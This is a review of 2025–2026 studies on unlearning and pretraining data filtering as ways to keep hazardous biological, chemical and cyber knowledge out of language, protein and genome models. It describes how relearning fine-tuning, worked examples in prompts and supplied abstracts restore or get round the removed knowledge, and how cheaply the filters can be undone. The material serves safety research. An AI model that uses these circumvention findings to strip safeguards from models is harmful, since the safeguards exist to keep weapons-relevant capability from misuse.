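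Ko and colleagues found a similar pattern with three methods based on gradient ascent or NPO, which they applied to a forget set about weapons, drug abuse and other harmful subjects. Between 31.7% and 75.2% of the answers to keyword questions got the lowest score. All three models nevertheless improved on TruthfulQA, probably because the researchers had used it as the retain set. Testing a model on its retain set will therefore make unlearning look less damaging than it is.

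Ko and colleagues tried two ways to restore the lost knowledge in one of the gradient-ascent models. Fine-tuning the model on the questions it had failed restored good answers to the keyword questions but also brought back harmful content. The share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% or 90%, depending on the variant, and the variant that brought back less harmful content left far more new holes. Unlearning again with the failed questions in the retain set kept harmful answers at zero, but after each of three rounds, a fresh search found new questions that the model failed, with 87% to 95% of answers getting the lowest score. Ko and colleagues call this an "onion effect".

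The experiments used models of about 7 billion weights, small forget sets, and a language model as the judge. A larger model might separate virology from bioweapons more cleanly. Even so, the failed repairs suggest that a few omissions from the retain set don't explain the holes.

### Methods built to resist relearning

Two papers from 2026 offer nearly the same explanation for why unlearning is so easy to undo. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded a model's activations on hazardous text and used principal component analysis to rank the directions in which those activations vary, from most variation to least. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and carry what the texts have in common, such as their general subject, while many minor directions carry the details of particular facts.

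Xiao and colleagues found that existing methods mostly change the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. The minor directions recover much less. With some simplifying assumptions, they derive that after *T* steps of relearning, the share of the change an attacker has reversed along a given direction is about

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes about a hundred times as many steps to recover. They add that more steps may not help much, because fine-tuning on some facts gives no consistent push towards the peculiar details of others.

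Their remedy, minor component unlearning, removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so the changes fall mainly on the minor ones. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on separate facts. The scores below are for cybersecurity, on a model that initially scored 57.6%. "MLP breaking" is a method similar to circuit breaking, and CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, filters common directions out of the weight updates.

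| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination is a large improvement on anything available in 2024, and it left the model's MMLU score within half a point of the original. On biology, the same combination went from 22.8% to 26.4%, which is close to chance. But most of the gain comes from CIR. Adding minor components to RMU alone achieved almost nothing on cybersecurity, and in another comparison a different addition to CIR gave a lower score after relearning, 28.5%. The evidence for the explanation itself is stronger. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, the score after relearning was 37.6%, no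 better than with CIR alone.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) takes the filtering further. It calculates the weight change that would raise the loss on the forget set, finds the most prominent directions in that change, and shrinks each in proportion to its prominence before applying the change once. This is meant to solve both problems with unlearning, because attackers recover the prominent directions and harmless text relies on them. In one model, 34% of the weight change made by a simulated attacker fell in the 50 most prominent directions of those analysed. The share was 33% to 41% for older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

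Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods on three models and five forget sets. They measured how much less likely each model was to give the unwanted answers after an attacker had fine-tuned it. RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as the best older method's in all 15 combinations of model and forget set. That can still be a modest reduction, because they stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount, and within that limit NPO and RMU barely unlearned any hazardous knowledge. The limit is fair, since a developer wants to keep the rest of the model intact, but it means the comparison reflects the older methods' side effects as much as their resistance to relearning.

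When the prompt included five worked examples of hazardous questions and answers, an unaltered 8-billion-weight model scored 0.517 on biology, the RMU version 0.294 and the RepSelect version 0.001. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and aimed the fine-tuning at the directions it had changed recovered less of the removed knowledge than one who fine-tuned the model as usual. This is encouraging, but Sondej and colleagues tested only one design of this attack, and they invite others to try more.

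RepSelect worked much less well against bad tendencies than against hazardous facts. On a forget set of answers that encouraged cruelty to animals, the average token probability after the attack was only about 13% lower than in the original model. Sondej and colleagues argue that small reductions multiply over a long answer, so that a particular 50-token reply becomes about a thousand times less likely. But a model can phrase the same advice in many ways, so it can still give that advice often after one wording becomes rare.

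A larger limitation of both papers is that the models unlearned short sentences stating the very facts that were later tested, covering 144 biology questions in one case and 189 in the other. Xiao and colleagues' relearning test for biology therefore rests on about 29 questions. Li and colleagues came closer to what a developer would do by unlearning whole biology papers, since nobody can list every dangerous fact in virology, but these were the papers behind the benchmark's biology questions. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried their method on much larger bodies of hazardous knowledge. The simulated attackers also had very little text to train on, at most a few hundred sentences for biology, and anyone with a shelf of textbooks could train for far longer.

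It is also unclear how much useful knowledge the new methods remove. Both papers measure this loss mainly with MMLU and predictions of Wikipedia text. MMLU is one of the tests on which the score of Ko and colleagues' RMU model changed by only about a point, even though the model failed to explain what virology is for.

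## Experiments that filter the training text of language models

Fine-tuning has repeatedly brought back knowledge that researchers thought they had removed from a model. To test whether filtering does better, researchers have to pretrain at least two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered, which is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about five days to train on 128 graphics processors. Most of the evidence on language models comes from three studies: O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025, a study that the AI company Anthropic published the same month, and one by Rathi and Radford from January 2026.

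### Building a filter

O'Brien and colleagues based their filter on the WMDP forget set, a collection of 24,453 biology papers on subjects close to biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from these papers, then kept the 6,178 terms that seemed relevant to biological risk and were common enough in these papers compared with general biology papers. Some were as broad as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million web documents in the main stage of pretraining.

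A flagged document could then go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which decided whether to remove it or put it back. The "strong" filter skipped this step and removed every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training and used the classifier only for the last 50 billion, a stage with better text and more science. In that stage, the weak filter removed 4.96% of documents and the strong filter removed 9.36%. The two filters were therefore more alike than their names suggest. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model processed the same number of tokens.

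*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. It compared six classifier methods. The one that used the least compute searched for names on a list of sensitive items. The one that used the most prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models, to judge each document against written rules. Another compared how well two models, one of them specialised in weapons text, predicted a document, which was probably hazardous if the specialised model did much better.

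Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. They removed every document that this model scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, using the same number of documents for both.

### How much knowledge the filters removed

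Both teams measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP questions, and O'Brien and colleagues found that many of these are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology section. Three other language models that saw only the answer options all chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers dropped those and kept the other 868. They also built a second test that doesn't show the model a list of options, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each possible answer separately.

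In Anthropic's study, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each give or take 0.4 points. The company described this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if measured from the 25% expected by chance. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, which is one-third less. Measured against the whole score, the reduction is only 9%. Measuring from chance is fairer because no filter can remove lucky guesses, but it makes a difference of 2.9 points sound large. If the models guessed on every question whose answer they hadn't learned, the unfiltered one had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%.

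The same calculation puts the two studies on one scale. The first three rows are for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reduction above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 46% |
| Easily guessed questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| No options shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | all of it |
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP questions | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

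The strong filter brought the model to chance on the test without options but left it ten points above chance on the multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would help it even after they removed the easiest questions. That is plausible, but the test without options is also harder. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it, so a smaller drop was enough to reach chance. They did rule out that filtered models were just unused to the question format, because extra training on about 99,000 general multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each.

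Neither team found much collateral loss. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a general exam, from 44.9% to 43.2%, and their weak filter left it at 44.8%. Scores on other tests of reading and common sense either improved or barely changed. They also report only minor effects on their general tests, which include high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of their benign biology test because those subjects overlap with WMDP. This is reasonable for a test of unrelated knowledge, but they therefore didn't separately measure the loss in ordinary virology, where RMU had done some of its worst damage. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, or in predicting prose and code. Their results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret.

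### What a filter misses and what it wastes

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. A filter can reach perfect recall by removing everything, so both numbers are needed to judge it.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword list had 98% recall and 44% precision. In a test collection with 1,000 hazardous documents, the list would catch 980 and miss 20. Those 980 would be 44% of the documents removed, so the list would remove about 2,230 in total (980 ÷ 0.44), including about 1,250 harmless ones.

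These figures depend heavily on the test collection. It held 30,330 documents, 36% of them hazardous, a far higher share than anyone would expect on the web. It included 7,664 web documents that the researchers had selected because the list had flagged them, so the list could not miss any hazardous document in that group, and every harmless one counted as a mistake. Without that group, recall was still 98% but precision was 58%, so the list would have flagged about 710 harmless documents along with the 980 hazardous ones.

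On a real collection, precision depends on how common hazardous text is:

precision = recall × share of documents that are hazardous ÷ share removed.

The list removed 8.42% of the web documents. If 1% of the documents were hazardous and recall were still 98%, precision would be 0.98 × 1% ÷ 8.42%, or about 12%. For every 980 hazardous documents, the list would then remove about 7,400 harmless ones. If only 0.1% were hazardous, that number would be about 83,000. With 1% hazardous and 98% recall, the list would also miss about 80,000 hazardous documents in total.

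The true share is unknown because O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data, which would have taken too much labelling. They think the rate of false alarms was probably high. The removed documents included a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, and most of those removed from StackExchange, a set of question-and-answer sites, looked harmless. Another clue comes from a version of the filter that removed a document only if the classifier scored it at least 0.5. That version removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the list alone.

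The 98% recall is uncertain too, because the terms on the list came from the same collection of papers as most of the hazardous test documents. The researchers had a language model rewrite some papers as lectures, articles and exams to add variety, but a forum post or a badly scanned manual might use different words. Their best evidence that recall was high enough is indirect: the filtered model would probably have scored above chance on the questions without options if the list had missed much of the relevant text.

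Chen and colleagues found that a good score on a test collection doesn't guarantee a good filter. They had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write hazardous and harmless ones. The classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these, with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. But when they used the Sonnet classifier as a second check on what the small model had flagged, this filter slightly raised the hazardous-question score of the language model trained on the filtered text. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the invented documents.

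In Rathi and Radford's experiments, even a small rise in labelling errors made an accurate filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this also removes more of the useful knowledge. Other researchers have tried training methods that tolerate mislabelled text.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filters that remove whole documents discard harmless text and leave some hazardous text behind, because the two often appear in the same document. Rathi and Radford measured this for medicine, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to learn much about weapons. About 77% of the web documents in their collection contained at least one medical token. A document-level classifier flagged only 18% of documents, and half the tokens in those were not medical.

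The researchers trained a classifier to judge individual tokens in context, since "virus" means different things in medical and computer security articles. To get examples, they used a tool that breaks a large model's activations down into recognisable topics, and labelled tokens that strongly activated medical ones. They then tried two ways of filtering, masking and removal. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

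One experiment filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training text of models with 521 million weights. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens reduced biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents did.

Token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in a model with 1.8 billion weights. This means that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with an estimated 1/7,000 of the training computation. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

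Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of a model's size. A 30-fold slowdown then corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one with about 22 million. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million weights, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extending a trend line past the models they trained. The exact multiple is therefore less certain than the large gap between the two methods. It also measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, and teaching it medicine afterwards would not take 7,000 times as much work.

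The effect was obvious in written answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media. The paper says in one place that correct answers to consumer health questions fell tenfold, and in another that they fell up to twentyfold. Answers to ordinary questions got only slightly worse.

Token filtering did cost some biology, the subject nearest to medicine. Although Rathi and Radford's main text reports no noticeable loss, the caption to their multiple-choice results notes a slight reduction in biology. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated much of the set-up in order to test a training method of their own, and their measurements make the loss clearer. They tracked how much worse each model became at predicting the correct answer to exam questions. In models with about a billion weights,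 the loss (prediction error) rose as follows:

| Filter | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

With either filter, the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine. On this evidence, filtering tokens removed more medical knowledge but didn't separate it from biology any more cleanly. Glarou and Jaggi compared only one setting of each filter at this size, so their result doesn't overturn the wider comparison in the 521-million-weight models. But it suggests that a developer who removes virology thoroughly should expect to lose some neighbouring biology.

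### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens on the WMDP forget set, the papers that had also guided the filter. The longest comparable test they found in earlier work ran for 3,000 steps. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. The filtered models resisted tampering best in every test except one, which manipulated the models' activations directly. O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering outperformed existing safeguards by more than tenfold.

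The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, to imitate a company adapting a model for an unrelated purpose. This quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions, as one would expect if those models had never learned the hazardous knowledge.

Three hundred million tokens is still a small amount of training. The longest runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands. They argue that good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since even the harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce, and dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. This argument is fair for secret or scattered knowledge but weaker for knowledge in published papers. Much of the WMDP project's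 work also went into writing questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the effort of collecting such text relates to its effect on a model.

A later test makes slow relearning weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seemed in 2025. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the filtered model's advantage in resisting fine-tuning could disappear or even reverse after a change to the models that left their outputs the same. They ran each comparison three times, for a few hundred steps, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a run of 10,000.

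Chen and colleagues left tests of fine-tuning to future work. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers and counted the tokens each model needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Among their largest models, the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the one unlearned with RMU, the one trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model had looked safest, since it was about three times as bad at predicting medical text as the model trained with token removal. It lost most of that lead within a few steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models got better at predicting medical text gradually.

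When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40% of pretraining, the filter was about ten times less effective than one applied from the start. They think this could help companies that want an unrestricted model for trusted users. If most of a filter's benefit comes from early training, a developer could filter from the beginning and add the missing text later, without paying for a second full pretraining run. Rathi and Radford expect adding the text to remain expensive for an attacker, but any well-funded group that had the text could also do it.

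### Why the margins over unlearning disagree

| Study | Filter | Compared with | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents | Circuit breaking | over 10 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Documents | RMU | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Tokens, masked | RMU | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Tokens, removed | RMU | 13 times |

Both studies filtered documents, but one found a margin of more than ten and the other a margin of 1.5. How the two teams measured recovery matters more to this difference than which unlearning method they chose. The choice of method probably explains little, since circuit breaking and RMU work in similar ways and fine-tuning quickly defeats both.

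Rathi and Radford measured how much training on medical papers a filtered model needed before it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, with no extra training on medical papers. A filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning the papers' vocabulary, headings and stock phrases, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about specific facts, which familiarity with the writing style helps much less with.

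The absolute numbers support this explanation. By Rathi and Radford's measure, Glarou and Jaggi's billion-weight model with document filtering caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 300 million tokens, about 3,000 times as much. Differences in model size and subject are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Glarou and Jaggi's figure doesn't measure how much text it takes to teach a model medicine. O'Brien and colleagues stopped testing at 300 million tokens, so their result doesn't show where filtering fails.

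The "over 10 times" figure is also less exact, because it compares the longest attack the filtered models withstood with the few hundred steps or fewer that usually defeat other safeguards. The true ratio could be larger. Rathi and Radford also looked for the fastest recovery from each model separately, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attacks on all of theirs. Rosati and colleagues' result makes that difference look more important, since a model may resist one way of fine-tuning better than another for reasons unrelated to the knowledge it contains.

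Model size could also explain part of the gap. In all of Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, but resistance fell faster for RMU than for filtering as models grew. If that trend continued from 1.8 billion to 6.9 billion weights, document filtering's margin over RMU would be wider than 1.5.

The 13-fold margin for token filtering needs an independent check. It implies that token filtering took almost nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, but Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of 2.2 in their billion-weight models and 1.3 in their smallest. The studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Glarou and Jaggi's ratio rose with model size and they used somewhat different training settings. Until someone repeats the comparison in larger models, it is safer to say only that token filtering lasts longer than document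 filtering.

### Hazardous text in the prompt, and combined defences

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering still works when the user supplies the missing text. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget set, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who could see the abstract. The tested models saw only the question in the "closed-book" version and also saw the abstract in the "open-book" version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so filtering failed when the missing text was in the prompt.

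The questions mostly tested whether a model could find an answer in the material it was given. Guiding someone through a long laboratory procedure takes more than that, and a model without the background knowledge might do it poorly. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would do.

Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking did badly on the open-book test, even though the prompt contained the abstract. They also resisted prompts containing worked examples and direct manipulation of activations better than models that had only been filtered. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. The extra protection may not survive even ordinary use, since fine-tuning on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model.

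Glarou and Jaggi found a similar result for fine-tuning alone. When they applied RMU to models they had already filtered, it took 1.3 to 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model, which is a small gain for a second layer of defence. However, resistance to fine-tuning matters less for a company that keeps its weights private, and the better open-book result is a good reason for such a company to use both methods.

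O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. One version of the papers would look plausible to a non-expert, and the other was close to nonsense. The false papers slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions. On other tests, they raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

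### Where filtering works less well

O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering is suited to keeping precise knowledge out of a model but badly suited to preventing general tendencies. They tested a model with 1.7 billion weights that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Fine-tuning it to behave badly was only slightly harder than with an unfiltered model, and prompts containing examples of bad behaviour were substantially more effective on it. Facts about viruses appear in a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents has few other ways to learn them, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no special facts.

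Some researchers had worried that filtering out hazardous knowledge would make models worse at refusing questions about it, because a model may need to understand a subject to recognise such questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and did not refuse notably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only needed to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, it was worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily have it refuse some medical subjects and discuss others.

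Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies available in 2026 that filtering lasts best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and that it has not produced durable safeguards for narrower scientific topics. This is a problem for filtering weapons knowledge, because a developer would like to remove a narrow set of dangerous methods and keep the rest of virology. O'Brien and colleagues' list worked partly because it was broad. Computer security may be harder still, because attack and defence use much of the same knowledge.

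It is also unclear whether filtering will keep working as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that the upward trend in their results could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Among the models in these experiments whose sizes are public, the largest had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. All three studies concern models of ordinary language, and the same approach may not work for models trained on biological sequences, which *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines.

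## Filtering virus data from biological models

Some language models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common amino acids. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings with some letters hidden, and learns to fill them in. *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement about its protein model of that name, explains that a model can do this well only by learning how a protein's sequence relates to its shape and function. Genome models work on DNA, which has four letters. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes how one of them, Evo 2, learns by predicting the next letter, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word.

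Researchers use these models to design new proteins and to predict what a mutation will do. The companies BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned a model from the ESM family on the spike protein of the Covid virus. According to EvolutionaryScale, the fine-tuned model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization named them. But a model that can predict which mutations help a virus escape antibodies could also help someone make a virus more dangerous, so a few developers leave virus data out of training.

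Very few developers of biological AI models filter their training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Excluding the leading general-purpose chatbots, only 1.4% had any documented safeguard, and about a third of those, or roughly six models, filtered their training data. Filtering matters more than you would expect from this number, because the six include some of the best-known models in the field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

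### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

EvolutionaryScale released the weights of ESM3-open, a version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters. The largest version has 98 billion. Before training ESM3-open, the developers removed sequences found only in viruses, along with any sequence from organisms on the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Filtering made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only slightly worse on other proteins.

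Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers excluded every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept the viruses that infect bacteria. They did this to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at predicting the DNA of human viruses and at related tasks.

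Both teams decided for themselves what to exclude. Brian Hie, a Stanford computational biologist who worked on Evo, told The New York Times (2026), "We just wanted to be extra careful." Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, called the precaution commendable because developers get no guidance. The newspaper added that Evo can't generate the genomes of viruses that could threaten humans. That may be true of the model as released, but anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further.

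In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested what further training would do by fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect humans. They withheld their code and some of their methods because they were worried about misuse.

The fine-tuned model recovered only a little of the missing ability. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next letter, and blind guessing among four letters gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 virus genomes that the model had not seen, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55, which is still close to guessing. A control model fine-tuned on bacterial viruses scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. On the genomes used for fine-tuning, perplexity fell to 2.16, so much of the gain was probably memorisation.

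The second test asked which mutations help the Covid virus evade antibodies. Given one mutation that does and one that doesn't, the fine-tuned model would pick the right one about 59% of the time, while the original Evo 2 did no better than chance. An attacker would gain nothing by retraining Evo 2 for this purpose, because an existing tool built for the task is right about 80% of the time. Black and colleagues point out that a single retrained genome model might serve many other purposes they didn't test, including writing new sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) also found that filtering is weak as the only safeguard for models of this kind.

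Neither study could measure how much of the lost ability came back, since nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with.

### Proteins with and without viruses

Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made that comparison for proteins in October 2026. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. All used the design of ESM-2, the protein model that other developers most often build on.

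The researchers sorted viral proteins into nested tiers, each contained in the one before:

| Tier | Proteins in the tier | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and close relatives found elsewhere | Filter |
| 1 | All viral proteins | Filter |
| 2 | Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Filter, except in the largest model |
| 3 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans | Filter, except in the largest model |
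| 4 | Proteins of viral pathogens of concern | Testing only |
| 5 | Influenza A proteins | Testing only |

They then gave the models three tasks. The first was the training task, filling in hidden amino acids. The second was to rank mutations by how much they would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. The third was to predict which distant parts of the amino acid chain touch once the protein folds.

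Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins. With the tier 0 filter, the loss of the 650-million-weight model rose by 0.161 on viral proteins, which means the probability it gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 15% on average. On other proteins the change was under 1%. In the second task, filtering clearly hurt only the two largest models. The correlation between their rankings and the measurements (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) fell by 0.068 for the model with 650 million weights and by 0.124 for the one with 3 billion. Under the tier 1 filter, the same two models' accuracy on the folding task fell by 1.7 and 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose slightly on non-viral ones.

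Filtering did very little damage outside virology, less than in the language-model experiments, where removing medicine also weakened biology. Protein data is easier to filter precisely because sequences are labelled with the organism they come from, whereas web pages are not labelled as hazardous. However, the filter removed viruses in general, most of which nobody would use as a weapon, and Black and colleagues warn that weakening a model's knowledge of viruses may also hold back vaccine design.

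The damage was also very uneven across virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss on the first task among families with enough test sequences. On the second task, the correlation fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of laboratory measurements. The six retrovirus sets, where it fell by an average of 0.342, accounted for just over half of the total drop. The researchers could not be confident of a drop in any other family, and the fall for the influenza family was only 0.018.

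Maiwald and colleagues trace this to how well the unfiltered model performed on each family. It was much better on retroviruses than on any other family, so its performance could fall furthest there. A developer who reported only the average would imply that the filter protects against viruses in general, even though it barely changed the model's results for influenza on the second task.

### Why larger models lost more and cost more to restore

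Filtering hurt larger models more because they would otherwise have learned more. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations improved by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071, about 36% as much, for the models with the tier 1 filter. On non-viral mutations, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. At least at these sizes, a bigger model evidently can't make up for missing viral proteins by learning more from other proteins.

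The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins, and the lost performance came back almost completely. They count a model as recovered when it matches an unfiltered model of the same size. They put the most expensive case at $47 to $79 of computing, and applying the same price to their other measurements gives the rest of this table:

| Weights | Filling in amino acids | Predicting mutation effects |
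|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The computation required rises with model size because each token takes more computation and the larger model has a wider gap to close. The larger model learns faster from each batch of data, but not by enough to compensate.

Eighty dollars is not much of an obstacle, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard on its own. Their figure covers computing but not the work of finding suitable data. They think this omission is reasonable for proteins because most of the data is already public. For ordinary language models, they estimate that a fine-tuning run like those O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models would cost about $50 in computing.

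A filtered model can recover some of its lost ability without viral data. Further training on material that the filter had allowed closed between a third and two-thirds of the original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations, depending on the test. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

In the protein models, recovery took a larger share of the original training as models grew, at least for filling in amino acids. This seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, who found that the share shrank as GPT-2-style language models grew. Pretraining may explain part of the disagreement, because the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger models got more. Judging by the published computing figures, the 650-million-weight protein model, about four times the size of the 150-million-weight one, needed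 two to four times as many tokens to recover. If it had also had about four times as much pretraining data, the share needed for recovery would probably have fallen. This is a rough calculation, because longer pretraining would also have widened the gap to be closed. Restoring a larger protein model still takes more compute in total, and the researchers think this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones.

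The team trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the differences between sizes. They tested only one design, ESM-2, which is relatively poor at viral proteins. They trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have made filtering look stronger. Filtering may have less effect on newer protein models that look up related sequences as they run, just as a filtered chatbot can still answer from a pasted document.

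None of the three tasks measures the risk that someone makes a harmful virus, and nobody has yet built a test for estimating how much that risk changes when the correlation changes.

### Restricting the data itself

If someone with the right data can undo the filter for less than the price of a pair of shoes, the remaining options are to control the models or the data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, takes the first route, with checks on users that become stricter for riskier tools. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, take the second. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it:

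| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
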